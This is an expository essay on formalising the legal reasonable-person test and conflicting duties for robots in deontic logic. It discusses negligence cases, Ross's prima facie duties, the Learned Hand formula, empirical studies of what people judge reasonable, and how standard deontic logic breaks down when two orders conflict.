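# Reasonable-person tests in deontic logic for robots with conflicting duties

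## The reasonable person and the logic of duties

In law, the reasonable person test compares someone's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. Deontic logic is the logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. Judges developed the test one case at a time, and logicians worked out deontic logic mostly in the twentieth century, with little contact between the two groups. Robotics gives a practical reason to combine the test with the logic, because an engineer who wants a robot to behave reasonably has to give it something it can compute, and logical rules are one candidate.

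In Bartneck's podcast interview *The Laws Of Robotics* (2021), the philosopher Sean Welsh describes a robot that passes a child drowning in a pond on its way to buy milk. Its owner ordered the milk and said nothing about rescuing anyone. Welsh remarks that people would think badly of the robot if it carried on with its errand. Hardly anyone needs an argument for that, but it is unclear how a machine could get from an order to buy milk and the sight of a drowning child to the answer a reasonable person would reach.

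Adding a rule about rescue would cover the pond case, but such a rule can also require too much. Welsh brings up the pond while explaining the novelist Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. He imagines a robot, bought to wash clothes and mow the lawn, that follows this law by leaving to rescue children in Africa and charging the trip to its owner's card. He also points to cases where every option harms someone, so the robot would violate the law whatever it did and end up in a deadlock. A reasonable person would pull the child out of the pond, but would not fly to Africa to rescue others or freeze when every option causes harm. Welsh doubts that a handful of rules can capture this judgment, and he notes that lawyers already have a name for what enables people to exercise it.

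### The prudent man and the hayrick

The best-known statement of the test comes from the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). Menlove had built a haystack near the edge of his land in Shropshire, close to two cottages owned by Vaughan. Badly stacked hay can ferment, heat up and catch fire by itself, and Menlove was warned of the danger repeatedly over five weeks. His stock was insured, and when someone advised him to take the stack down, he said "he would chance it." He did cut a kind of chimney through the hay as a precaution, but the stack caught fire anyway, perhaps because of the chimney. The fire spread to his barn and stables and then destroyed Vaughan's cottages.

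The trial judge told the jury that Menlove had to act with the reasonable caution that a prudent man would have exercised in such circumstances. The jury found for Vaughan, and Menlove's lawyers asked for a new trial. They argued that ordinary prudence was too uncertain a standard because it varies with people's faculties. In their view, the jury should have considered only whether Menlove had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement. If he had, he should not have to pay for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence". They added that he had a right to put his stack as near to his boundary as he pleased.

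Chief Justice Tindal answered the complaint about uncertainty by saying that the best-judgement test would itself "leave so vague a line as to afford no rule at all", since judgement varies from person to person as much as the length of their feet. Fairness also supports his view, because Vaughan loses his cottages whether his neighbour is careless or unintelligent. Tindal denied that he was inventing anything. Courts already used the prudent man to judge people who had borrowed goods, such as a borrower who left the stable door open and lost the horse to thieves. His citations suggest that the reasonable person predates Vaughan v Menlove, although lawyers often call the case its origin. One of his colleagues said more bluntly that the remark about chancing it suggested Menlove had his insurance in mind.

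Two features of the judgment matter for robots. First, the court assessed conduct from the outside, so the test does not depend on the defendant's sincerity or inner life, which makes it easier to apply to a machine. Second, Tindal never specified what a prudent man does with damp hay. He answered the objection that the standard was hard to apply by saying that juries had always managed it. The content of the test therefore depends on the jurors' judgment, which a robot cannot consult when it has to decide what to do.

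The parallel between Menlove and the robot is imperfect, though, because Menlove created the danger himself. English common law has traditionally imposed no general duty on strangers to rescue each other, and negligence requires a duty of care as a separate element. Welsh uses "reasonable person" more broadly than a negligence lawyer would, to mean the sense of what to do that people rely on wherever written law gives no answer.

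### Rules and standards

"Do not exceed 50 km/h" is a rule, while "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which examines whether AI models track human legal judgments, follows the legal scholar Benjamin Zipursky in explaining the difference. In his account, a provision works as a standard when applying it draws on a broader set of capacities for judgement, typically including reasoning about purposes.

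A driver knows before she sets off what a speed limit requires, and she and a police officer with a radar gun will get the same answer when they check her compliance. But the rule fits some situations badly. Driving just under the limit past a school gate in thick fog complies with it, and briefly exceeding it to get clear of a skidding lorry breaks it. A person can break the rule for a moment, but a machine that treats the limit as absolute cannot. For this reason, *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) explores what it would take to let automated vehicles break traffic rules, including speed limits and the ban on mounting the pavement, when doing so minimises risk.

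A standard covers the fog and the lorry even if nobody foresaw them. In an example from *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, a grocery store has to clean up spilt milk within a reasonable time, and what counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances. But the person who must comply has to work out what is reasonable, and may learn only afterwards, in court, whether she got it right. Menlove's lawyers were right that this is uncertain. The store manager could find out how long other stores take, but that would only be evidence, since other stores could all be too slow. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* treats reasonable care as a judgement about what is appropriate, not just a count of what others do.

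The drawbacks of a standard are even greater for machines, and recent proposals deal with them in opposite ways. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) treats the application of reasonable care to AI decisions as a hard problem and suggests an interim measure, that the system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. This is still a standard, because someone has to judge what the human would have done. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" for the developers of AI agents, under which reasonable care depends on whether the developer built specific, identifiable features into the system, such as gates that verify constraints. Despite its name, this looks very much like a set of rules, because an auditor could check the features against a list. That gives more certainty, but as in the example of the foggy school gate, someone could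 comply with every item and still behave unreasonably.

### Duties that can lose to other duties

The robot at the pond has an order to carry out and a child to save, and it cannot do both at once. Moral philosophy's standard vocabulary for such conflicts comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971). A prima facie duty binds unless a weightier duty overrides it. The duty all things considered is what the agent ought to do given the weight of every relevant duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) calls the concept of a prima facie duty the most innovative element of his theory.

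1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross’s Ethics of “Prima Facie” Duties* (2023) gives an everyday example. You have promised to meet a friend for lunch. As you leave, your mother calls to say she has had an accident and needs you to drive her to the hospital. You have a prima facie duty to keep your promise and another to help your mother, and nearly everyone agrees that the duty to help her is stronger.

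Ross thought the promise still bound you after the phone rang. In *What Makes Right Actions Right*, he worries that the term "prima facie" suggests a first impression that may be illusory, whereas he means an objective fact about the situation. Each prima facie duty arises from one element of the situation (you promised; she is hurt), and duty proper arises from the whole of it. He considered using the word "claim" instead. The friend has a claim on you, and so does the person whose distress you could relieve by breaking the promise. This fits how people behave, since they ring the restaurant and apologise, which would make little sense if the promise no longer bound them.

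The encyclopedia entry *ROSS, William David (1877-1971)* lists Ross's prima facie duties, which include keeping promises, making reparation for wrongs, gratitude, doing good to others and not harming them. Ross holds that we can be certain we have these duties, but that we have only "probable opinion" about what we ought to do in the end.

A programmer could almost type in Ross's list of general duties, because each is tied to a recognisable feature of a situation. But Ross offers no formula for weighing the duties against each other, and being reasonable depends on that weighing. Someone who knew every duty on the list but ignored them all would not count as reasonable.

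### Obligatory, permitted, forbidden

Deontic logic makes exact the connections between the everyday words "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden". Any one of them can be used with "not" to define the other two. The table starts from "obligatory" and uses examples from driving. It also includes "optional", which people often don't distinguish from "permitted" in ordinary speech.

| Notion | Definition | Example |
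| --- | --- | --- |
| Obligatory | starting point | stopping at a red light |
| Forbidden | it is obligatory not to do it | driving through the red light |
| Permitted | it is not obligatory to refrain from it | stopping at the red light; switching on the radio |
| Optional | neither doing it nor refraining is obligatory | switching on the radio |

The position of the "not" changes the meaning. "It is not obligatory to sound the horn" leaves the driver free not to sound it, while "It is obligatory not to sound the horn" forbids sounding it. One could equally start from "permitted" and define an act as obligatory if omitting it is not permitted.

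Stopping at the red light appears under "permitted" as well as "obligatory". It sounds odd to call a required act permitted, but logicians want everything obligatory to be permitted too. To get this result, they assume that no act is both obligatory and forbidden. The lunch appointment is a problem for that assumption, because keeping it is obligatory, since you promised, and also forbidden, since it means leaving your mother without a lift. If "obligatory" means duty all things considered, the problem disappears, because only the trip to the hospital is obligatory. If it means prima facie duty, the assumption is false, and a logic for robots with conflicting duties has to drop it or apply it only to the final verdict. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024), which formalises this family of notions for automated compliance checking, begins by distinguishing contradictions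 from conflicts. A contradiction, such as "The door is open and the door is not open", cannot be true, whereas a conflict is a pair of duties that nobody can fulfil together, which is common in ordinary life.

So far we have treated each act as a single unit. To state a rule that applies to everyone, we need to represent the parts of a sentence, using predicates and quantifiers. A predicate, such as "… is a driver" or "… warned …", is an expression with one or more gaps that becomes a true or false sentence when names fill the gaps. A quantifier specifies how many things a claim covers. The two usual ones are "for every x" and "there is at least one x". Their order matters. "For every child in danger there is someone who should help" allows a different helper for each child, whereas "There is someone who should help every child in danger" makes at least one person responsible for helping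 them all.

With these tools, we can write the speed limit as "for every x, if x is a driver on this street, then x is forbidden to exceed 50 km/h." From this rule and the fact that Alice is a driver on this street, a computer can deduce that Alice is forbidden to exceed 50 km/h. The word "forbidden" is essential because a speed limit still holds when drivers break it. Without that word, the sentence would mean that no driver on this street exceeds 50 km/h, and one speeding driver would make it false.

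"For every x, if x is a driver, then x is obliged to drive with reasonable care" is just as easy to write, and the computer can just as easily conclude that Alice is obliged to drive with reasonable care. It still can't determine what she should do about the fog. The notation can express standards, but we also need a way to determine, from facts that a machine can detect, when the predicate "drives with reasonable care" is true.

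### Attempts to join the two subjects

Moral philosophy and deontic logic share most of their vocabulary but have traditionally neglected each other's insights, according to Nair (2021) in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*. There are exceptions. *A Framework for Deontic Reasoning in Predicate Logic*, a Georgetown University dissertation, expresses obligation with predicates that apply to actions, partly because more philosophers can read predicate logic. Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* reports the use of machine learning to extract a decision principle from cases in which prima facie duties conflict. In *Rightful Machines*, Wright proposes handling conflicts of duty with a form of logic programming, guided by a theory of justice. Rane (2024) argues in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* that this legal standard gives useful guidelines for the behaviour that researchers should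 develop and stress-test in AI models.

Welsh's work connects the legal test and the logic most directly. In his 2017 chapter, *Formalizing Complex Normative Decisions with Predicate Logic and Graph Databases*, he argues that IF/THEN statements can handle simple norms, but harder decisions require a system that can cope with several clashing duties. He considers how the system represents the world more critical than the rules by which it reasons, which fits the trouble with "reasonable care" described above. He also says the main design goal should be for a system to pass a series of reasonable person tests, rather than to implement a particular moral theory.

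The argument for this aim is that people agree about verdicts far more than about theories. In Bartneck's earlier interview *The Good Robot* (2020), Welsh says that a rabbi, a priest and an imam would all be content for a robot to stack the dishwasher when asked, and he recommends starting with what is morally obvious. Similarly, Menlove's jurors could agree about the hayrick without sharing a theory of ethics. Welsh's doctoral thesis, *Exploratory moral code* (2019), follows the programming method of writing tests first and then code that passes them. Its "reactive duties" resemble Ross's prima facie duties, and its procedure ends in an action that represents duty all things considered.

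Passing a fixed list of cases would prove little by itself, because a programmer could type in the answers. The tests are informative only if the same general duties produce the right verdicts across many cases, preferably including some that the programmer had not seen. In the 2020 interview, Welsh compared the reasonable person to a filler for the gaps between statutes. He said that reproducing it in AI would be extraordinarily difficult and guessed that it would take 40 or 50 years of work.

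Part of that guess is already out of date, because predicting what ordinary people will call reasonable is no longer as remote as it seemed in 2020. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, used large language models to replicate three published studies of how lay people judge negligence, consent and contracts. Across nearly 10,000 simulated decisions, the models reproduced even patterns that contradict the textbooks. Welsh's system must also derive its verdict from duties that it represents explicitly, so that a person can see which duties applied and which one prevailed.

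## What a judgement of reasonableness contains

Someone who sues for negligence in a common-law court generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and caused them harm by doing so. A judge or jury uses the reasonable person test to decide whether there was a breach. Writing the test as rules for a robot requires knowing which facts they consider in making that decision, because the robot's description of its situation will have to contain them.

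### The facts that change the verdict

These facts appear in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a Second Circuit case from New York harbour. In it, Judge Learned Hand reviewed about a century of American rulings on leaving a moored boat unattended. Barges had attendants, called bargees, who sometimes went ashore. When an unattended boat broke loose and did damage, courts held some owners liable and excused others.

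Whether an absence is negligent depends largely on the circumstances and on how foreseeable the harm was. In *The Sadie*, the court found negligence because nobody stayed on the barge despite storm warnings. In *The Trenton*, a storm also blew up while the bargee was away for the night, but the court excused the absence because there had been no apparent danger. The test therefore has to consider only what someone could foresee at the time.

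People find it hard to ignore the outcome when they judge whether someone acted reasonably. Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025), in *The Nature of Reasonableness*, describe an experiment in which mock jurors assessed how therapists had handled a possibly dangerous patient. When jurors learned that the patient later became violent, 24% called the therapist negligent, compared with 6% when they learned that no violence followed and 9% when they heard nothing about the outcome. Kneer, in *The outcome-sensitivity of "reasonable"*, reports the same tendency in data from more than 7,400 people in the United States, Japan and Germany, and asks whether it is a bias or part of what the word means. Either way, anyone who uses human verdicts as a target for a robot will get a different target depending on whether they reveal the outcomes.

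A judgement of reasonableness also depends on what the agent knew and what it should have known. In *The East Indian*, a bargee went ashore for breakfast, and dock workers cast off some of his boat's lines while he was gone. The court counted his absence as a fault because he must have known that they tended to do this. A formal version of the test therefore needs a record of what the agent knew and another of what a reasonable agent in its place would have realised or found out. The second record is hard to write because deciding what belongs in it already requires a judgement of what is reasonable, which the rules were supposed to provide.

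Courts have sometimes found people negligent even though they followed the local custom. In *Clapp v. Young* (1843), a schooner broke loose in Provincetown Harbor and hit another ship. The court held the schooner liable even though nobody usually stayed aboard ships moored there. Hand took the same view in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), about tugs that had no working radios, missed the storm warnings and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. But in *Carroll Towing* he allowed that custom might decide whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night.

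Courts compare professionals with others in the same profession, so they measure a surgeon against other surgeons. In the leading English case, *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), doctors gave a patient electroconvulsive therapy without a relaxant drug, and he suffered fractures. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, and the jury found for the hospital. Following custom thus protected the doctors far more than it had protected the tug owners.

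Courts demand less of people in emergencies. In *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation Co.* (1941), an armed robber got into a New York taxi, and the driver braked and jumped out while it was still moving. The cab rolled on to the pavement and injured a mother and her two children. The court found no negligence, though jumping out of a moving taxi would ordinarily be a clear case of it. A formal version of the reasonable-person test would have to represent how much time the agent had to think, and probably also how much danger it was in.

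### Learned Hand's formula

Precautions also impose a burden, which was the last factor in Hand's explanation in *Carroll Towing*. In January 1944, the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, was tied up on the Manhattan side of the Hudson. Two men from a tug did a poor job of checking and readjusting its lines. The barge broke adrift with five others, hit a tanker whose propeller made a hole in it, and sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee had been away for 21 hours and had made up a story to explain his absence.

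Hand concluded from the earlier rulings that there could be no general rule about absent bargees, because the owner's duty depends on three quantities that vary from case to case. These are the probability *P* that the boat will break away, the gravity *L* of the resulting injury, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

The right-hand side is the expected loss. Suppose a precaution costs 100 and would prevent an accident with a probability of 0.001. If the accident would cause a loss of 50,000, the expected loss is 0.001 × 50,000 = 50. The precaution costs more than that, so leaving it out isn't negligent. If the accident would cause a loss of 200,000, the expected loss is 200, and leaving the precaution out is negligent.

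These verdicts are easily reversed. If the probability in the 50,000 case is 0.003 rather than 0.001, the expected loss rises to 150 and the omission becomes negligent, though hardly anyone on a pier could tell the two risks apart. The calculation also assumes that the precaution removes the whole risk. If it only halves the risk in the 200,000 case, it reduces the expected loss by 100, which equals *B*, and leaving it out is no longer negligent. A program would therefore have to compare *B* with the reduction in expected loss.

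A more basic objection is that the formula uses one scale for interests that courts may refuse to trade against each other. Scholars of law and economics, such as Richard Posner, take reasonable care to mean taking the precautions that are worth their cost. Their opponents tie it to fairness between people. Arthur Ripstein, for instance, looks for terms that everyone could accept as free and equal persons, and George Fletcher looks at whether people impose similar risks on each other. On views like these, one person's money should not be weighed against another person's leg. The formula can also give objectionable results if it is applied carelessly. For example, if *L* counts lost earnings, a driver owes less care on a street full of pensioners than on one full of bankers.

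Hand seems to have felt some of this. He wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", so the burden he had in mind included the loss of a man's freedom to go ashore, but he did not say what that freedom was worth.

Defenders of the formula can reply that it only structures a judgement that people still have to make. Hand introduced the algebra with the word "possibly" and put no figures into it. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, lists likelihood, severity and burden as "primary factors" but does not adopt the inequality. According to Tobia and colleagues, jury instructions rarely if ever mention the formula. *Demystifying the Enigma* (Hall, 2022) points out that judges tell jurors to ask what a reasonably prudent person would have done and give them no further direction.

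This reply works quite well for courts but much less well for engineers. Jurors can consider all three factors and reach a verdict without stating what a broken leg is worth. A program needs that figure to multiply *P* by *L*. If it doesn't multiply, it needs some other way to compare a broken leg with a sum of money, and the formula doesn't supply one.

Jaeger (2021) ran four experiments on how lay people judge whether someone behaved reasonably. Participants' judgments consistently depended on what other people do and never on whether precautions were worth their cost. In the first experiment, 99 US residents judged accident cases. Some were told that 10% of people in the defendant's position would have taken the precaution, and others that 90% would have. Jaeger also varied whether the precaution cost less than the expected loss.

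Jaeger's participants read a jury instruction that defined negligence as a lack of "ordinary care". Tobia and colleagues worry that this wording may have pushed them towards custom, but note that real instructions use similar words. People who have learned the economic test can apply it, since a small class of law and economics students who tried out the materials did so almost unanimously. Law professors in general are less supportive of it. In a survey of more than 600 of them, 84% accepted or leaned towards the view that assessments of reasonableness should consider what is ordinary or customary, 70% said the same of what is good, for example just or fair, and only 40% said it of what is efficient.

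### Average conduct or ideal conduct

Few legal theorists accept that "reasonable" simply means average, as it might if people judge by what others do. The tug owners without radios are a counterexample, since the average owner was careless. Justice Breyer of the US Supreme Court mocked the idea in a 2004 dissent about the police questioning of a seventeen-year-old boy. He observed that nobody wanted the court to pretend the boy was the statistically average person, who was a working, married, 35-year-old white woman with a high school degree.

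The main alternative is that "reasonable" means something like right or justified. Lord Reed took roughly this view in the UK Supreme Court in 2014. But requiring ideal conduct seems too demanding. A grocer who checked the floor every thirty seconds would be safer than one who checked every half hour, but nobody thinks negligence law requires such frequent checks. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes combined the ideal and the average in 1881, when he wrote of the "ideal average prudent man".

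Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, tested whether ordinary people combine the average and the ideal when they judge what is reasonable. He borrowed his method from Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe, who had found that people place the "normal" amount of something between the average and the ideal amount. In Tobia's first experiment, 48 Americans recruited online gave the reasonable quantity of twenty things, such as calories eaten in a day. He compared their mean answers with the averages and ideals that Bear and Knobe's participants had given. Seventeen of the twenty means fell between the two, compared with the third or so expected by chance. In the second experiment, 59 people answered the same questions while imagining that they were jurors, and eighteen of the twenty means fell in between.

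Some of the twenty items would not matter to a court, so the third experiment used thirteen that were closer to real legal disputes. It split 217 people into groups that estimated the average, the ideal, the reasonable or the legally reasonable quantity. For eleven of the thirteen items, the reasonable quantity fell between the average and the ideal, and the count was the same for the legally reasonable quantity. The table gives some of the mean answers from the three experiments.

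| Quantity | Average | Reasonable | Ideal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weeks of delay before a criminal trial | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Hours of television a day | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Hours of notice before a landlord enters | 28 | 32 | 35 |
| Servings of vegetables a month | 34 | 46 | 68 |
| Unexpected cost on a $10,000 building project | $2,500 | $1,700 | $1,300 |

Tobia concluded that reasonableness is a hybrid, partly about what people do and partly about what they ought to do. Most of his data fit this well, but one result is weak. In the third experiment, when participants got no legal framing, their answers tracked the ideals closely, and the averages did not add significantly to the prediction (p = 0.047, against a threshold of 0.003 set to account for the many tests he was running). The model that combined averages and ideals was only about twice as well supported as the model with ideals alone.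 In the other comparisons, the combined model was more than a thousand times better supported than a model with only averages or only ideals.

The analysis also used group means, which don't show what any individual thought. If half of a jury thinks a delay of 17 weeks is reasonable and the other half thinks 7, the mean is 12, although no juror believes 12 is right. A robot that aimed for the mean would match the data but satisfy no one. Tobia addresses a related possibility, that people consider only ideals and take the mean of those they find plausible. If so, the reasonable quantity should fall on either side of the ideal about equally often, but it nearly always fell on the side of the average.

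Tobia and colleagues later repeated the study with 2,351 people in Brazil, Colombia, Germany, India, Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United States. Participants estimated average, ideal or legally reasonable quantities for 33 items in their own languages. The team reports a shared core across the samples, which included a group of Polish legal experts. This is a much broader test than the original, though most of the countries are European and some of the groups were convenience samples of young people (the Lithuanian participants had a mean age under twenty).

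Studies of how people use the word are more mixed. *What's the matter with 'reasonable'?* used machine learning to sort lay uses of "reasonable" into descriptive and evaluative ones, and classified most as evaluative. That favours the view that reasonableness is about what is good, and counts somewhat against the hybrid. Words that often replace "reasonable" in jury instructions, such as "ordinary" and "prudent", were classified as descriptive, which suggests that the exact wording of an instruction could sway a jury. Tobia and colleagues discuss a similar analysis of Reddit comments by Lucien Baumgartner and Markus Kneer, in which 53% of uses were evaluative and 17% purely descriptive. They infer from this variety that people use the word both ways. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, still defends the hybrid, and argues that the evidence counts against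 both intuitive cost-benefit analysis and a demanding moral criterion.

Even if the hybrid view is right, a programmer still has to choose which version of it to build. Tobia distinguishes three that all fit his data. The first starts from the ideal and relaxes it where people commonly fall short. The second starts from common practice and corrects it where the practice is bad. The third gives both weight in every case. A robot built on the first would need a good list of duties and a way to loosen them, while one built on the second would need a lot of data about behaviour and a way to recognise the bad habits in it. These two robots could easily act differently in a situation nobody has met before, where there is no common practice to consult.

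### Whose abilities and whose viewpoint

The standard is objective in that courts don't adjust it to each defendant's abilities. Menlove's limited intelligence did not excuse his negligence with the haystack. But courts do compare a child to a reasonable child of similar age, intelligence and experience, and a physically disabled person to a reasonable person with the same disability. A blind man is not negligent for failing to see a hole in the pavement, though he might be for walking there without a cane.

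These allowances have limits. In *Dellwo v. Pearson* (1961), the Minnesota Supreme Court held a twelve-year-old driving a motorboat to the standard of an adult, because other people on a lake can't tell when a child is at the wheel and adjust accordingly. Courts have traditionally made no allowance for mental illness either, partly because the public often can't recognise it the way they can recognise a child or a physical disability.

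Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg, in *How to make a reasonable person*, studied which of a defendant's features ordinary people would keep when they imagine a reasonable person in the defendant's place. They wrote eleven fictional cases, including one about an abused wife who shoots her husband during an attack, and listed fifteen facts about each defendant. One group of 150 participants rated how normal, how controllable and how relevant to the outcome each fact was. Another 200 judged, among other things, which of the facts would also be true of the reasonable person.

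Participants kept 59% of the facts and said that only 6% would be different. Nearly all of the changes were to what the defendant did. Normality best predicted which facts they kept, and they were more likely to change a fact if it was abnormal, relevant and under the defendant's control. This resembles the allowances courts make, such as not blaming a blind man for his blindness. When Wu and colleagues asked whether the comparison should be with, say, a reasonable woman or a reasonable timid person, people were deeply split, with many answers clustered at the two ends of the scale. That split seems harder to reconcile with a single standard.

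Legal scholars also dispute whose viewpoint the supposedly neutral standard represents. Jewel (2019) argues that the "reasonable man" is a male, a disciplinarian father and a judge, and that appeals to his reason have historically justified inequality. Roman law's equivalent translates as "good father of a family". France, Belgium and Quebec have replaced that phrase in their civil codes to avoid the gender stereotype, although lawmakers often insisted that the meaning stayed the same. In *Ellison v. Brady* (1991), a US appeals court went further and judged a sexual harassment claim from the perspective of a reasonable woman, because men and women may see the same conduct differently.

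Spruill and Lewis (2023) argue in *How Do People Come to Judge What Is "Reasonable"?* that people's social and structural surroundings shape these judgements. If so, surveying more people won't settle what is reasonable. If 70% of those surveyed find a robot's behaviour acceptable and the other 30% are mostly the people it bumps into, someone still has to decide whether the majority is right.

### The same circumstances for a robot

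If a robot farmhand had built Menlove's haystack, its thermal camera could have detected the hay heating up long before a neighbour noticed any smell. But the robot might not have understood the neighbour's warning that the stack was dangerous. A court applying the test would have to ask what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances, and it isn't obvious whether those circumstances include the camera or the robot's poor grasp of speech.

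The allowances courts make for people could lower or raise the standard for a robot. If the robot's trouble with speech is like deafness, the court should compare it with a reasonable person who can't hear, but if its camera is like a professional's training, the court should hold it to a higher standard than a farmer with ordinary eyes. The allowance for emergencies may be smaller for a robot. Courts excuse a frightened taxi driver partly because he has no time to think, whereas a robot may react in a few milliseconds and does not panic. But a fast reaction is little use if the robot can't tell what it is looking at.

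Wu and colleagues studied only human defendants, but the pattern in their experiments suggests one way to choose. People more readily changed features that were relevant and under someone's control. A manufacturer controls nearly everything about its robot's senses, so by this logic a cheap camera is a poor excuse, more like a driver's decision to leave his glasses at home than like blindness. That seems roughly right for equipment the company could have bought. It is less clear for things that no robot can yet do, where the sensible complaint might be that the company shouldn't have put the robot in charge of hay at all.

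Custom among robots could be very weak evidence of what is reasonable, even where custom among farmers would be good evidence. A thousand farmers who stack hay the same way have made at least a thousand decisions, and some of them would probably have noticed if the method kept starting fires. A thousand robots with the same software may behave identically because of one decision by one engineer.

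Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, proposes a legal test for machines that cause accidents. Their makers are probably now subject to strict liability, which can require a company to pay even if it took every care. If the maker can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person, Abbott would replace strict liability with a negligence test. The court would apply this test to what the machine did, as it would with a person, instead of examining the machine's design. He expects the change to encourage companies to replace people with safer machines. Abbott (2020), in *Reasonable Robots*, adds that judging what the machine did would be simpler than judging its design.

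Abbott then argues that once machines are safer than people, courts should judge people against computers. Holmes had written about the "hasty and awkward" man whose neighbours suffer from his clumsiness, and Abbott says that we are all like that man compared with the reasonable computer.

*The T.J. Hooper* gives this some support. The tug owners had to pay because they had not adopted an available device that would have made the voyage safer, and one could say the same of a person who insists on doing a job that a machine does much better. But the person's fault would then be deciding to do the job by hand, and it would be odd to blame them for failing to react faster than any human can. The proposal also fits poorly with Tobia's finding that people set the reasonable amount short of the ideal, toward what others actually do.

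Being safer than human workers also doesn't make a robot reasonable, because a safety record covers thousands of hours of work and a negligence verdict is about one act. A robot could cause half as many injuries as human workers and still occasionally do something no sane person would do, such as driving over someone lying in plain view. Abbott's safety comparison would decide whether the negligence test applies, but the court would still have to decide what a reasonable machine would have done about the person on the ground, which can't be worked out from the safety record.

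Reactions to Abbott's work have not settled the matter. Conklin (2020), in *The Reasonable Robot Standard*, praises the insights in Abbott's book on AI and the law. In *Untangling AI Liability*, whose abstract Robinette reproduces, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey favour a more piecemeal approach, applying negligence to some uses of AI or kinds of harm, and product liability, strict liability or new legislation to others. Courts might then never need to decide in general what counts as the same circumstances for a robot. The farmhand's engineers would still need an answer for hay, because the robot has to decide whether a warm stack and a neighbour it can't understand are reason enough to pull the stack down.

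## Writing duties in deontic predicate logic

The farmhand's engineers have to write down at least two duties, one to follow the farmer's orders and one to prevent fires. The program must still give sensible answers when these duties conflict, as when the farmer tells the robot to leave a warm stack alone. Standard deontic logic, the usual starting point, handles such conflicts badly, and its failures are much of the argument for Welsh's alternative.

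### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic adds an operator, O, to the ordinary logic of whole sentences. O means "it is obligatory that". Letters such as *p* and *q* stand for sentences, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and → means "if … then". If *p* is "the car stops at the red light", O(*p*) means that stopping is obligatory, O(¬*p*) means that stopping is forbidden, and ¬O(¬*p*) means that stopping is permitted.

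Besides the truths of ordinary logic, the system has two axioms:

- K: O(*p* → *q*) → (O(*p*) → O(*q*)). If it ought to be that *q* holds whenever *p* does, and *p* is obligatory, then *q* is obligatory too.
- D: O(*p*) → ¬O(¬*p*). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

Logicians often call the system KD after these axioms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* gives "No Conflicts" as another name for D.

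The logic also has two rules of inference. Modus ponens derives *q* from *p* and *p* → *q*, and necessitation makes every theorem obligatory. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, warn against misreading necessitation. Although the rule makes "it is raining or it is not raining" obligatory, which is odd but harmless, it does not make rain obligatory whenever it rains.

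K and necessitation together imply that if *q* follows logically from *p*, then O(*q*) follows from O(*p*). For example, if you ought to buy milk and eggs, you ought to buy milk. We can call this principle inheritance, since a duty passes to everything that fulfilling it entails. It causes many of the problems discussed below.

Logicians usually interpret these formulas using possible worlds. A possible world makes each sentence letter either true or false. Some worlds are ideal relative to the actual one, meaning that everything that ought to happen does happen in them. O(*p*) is true if *p* is true in every ideal world, and *p* is permitted if it is true in at least one. The driver stops at the red light in all the ideal worlds, but the radio is on in some of them and off in others. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2014) explains that axiom D guarantees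 at least one ideal world.

O applies to a sentence, not to an act. O(*p*) means that it ought to be the case that the car stops, but it doesn't specify who should stop it. Von Wright's *Deontic Logic* (1951), which started the modern subject, instead treated acts as obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Bringsjord and colleagues complain that the textbook system contains neither agents nor actions, which makes it awkward to use for controlling a robot.

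### How two orders make everything obligatory

Suppose a robot has two owners. Ann orders it to buy milk, and Ben orders it not to. Let *p* be "the robot buys milk". We can then write the problem in four lines.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | O(*p*) | Ann's order |
| 2 | O(¬*p*) | Ben's order |
| 3 | O(*p* ∧ ¬*p*) | joining lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | ¬O(*p* ∧ ¬*p*) | nothing impossible is obligatory |

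Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other. Line 3 follows because *p* → (¬*p* → (*p* ∧ ¬*p*)) is a logical truth, so necessitation makes it obligatory. Two applications of K then combine the separate duties into a single duty to do both. Line 4 follows from D, because the negation of *p* ∧ ¬*p* is provable and therefore obligatory, and D rules out a conflicting duty to bring about *p* ∧ ¬*p*.

Dropping D removes line 4 but still allows deontic explosion, in which two conflicting obligations make everything obligatory. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so (*p* ∧ ¬*p*) → *q* is provable for any *q*. Inheritance then takes line 3 to O(*q*), where *q* could be "the robot burns down the shop". In terms of possible worlds, Ann and Ben have left no ideal worlds, so every sentence is trivially true in all of them.

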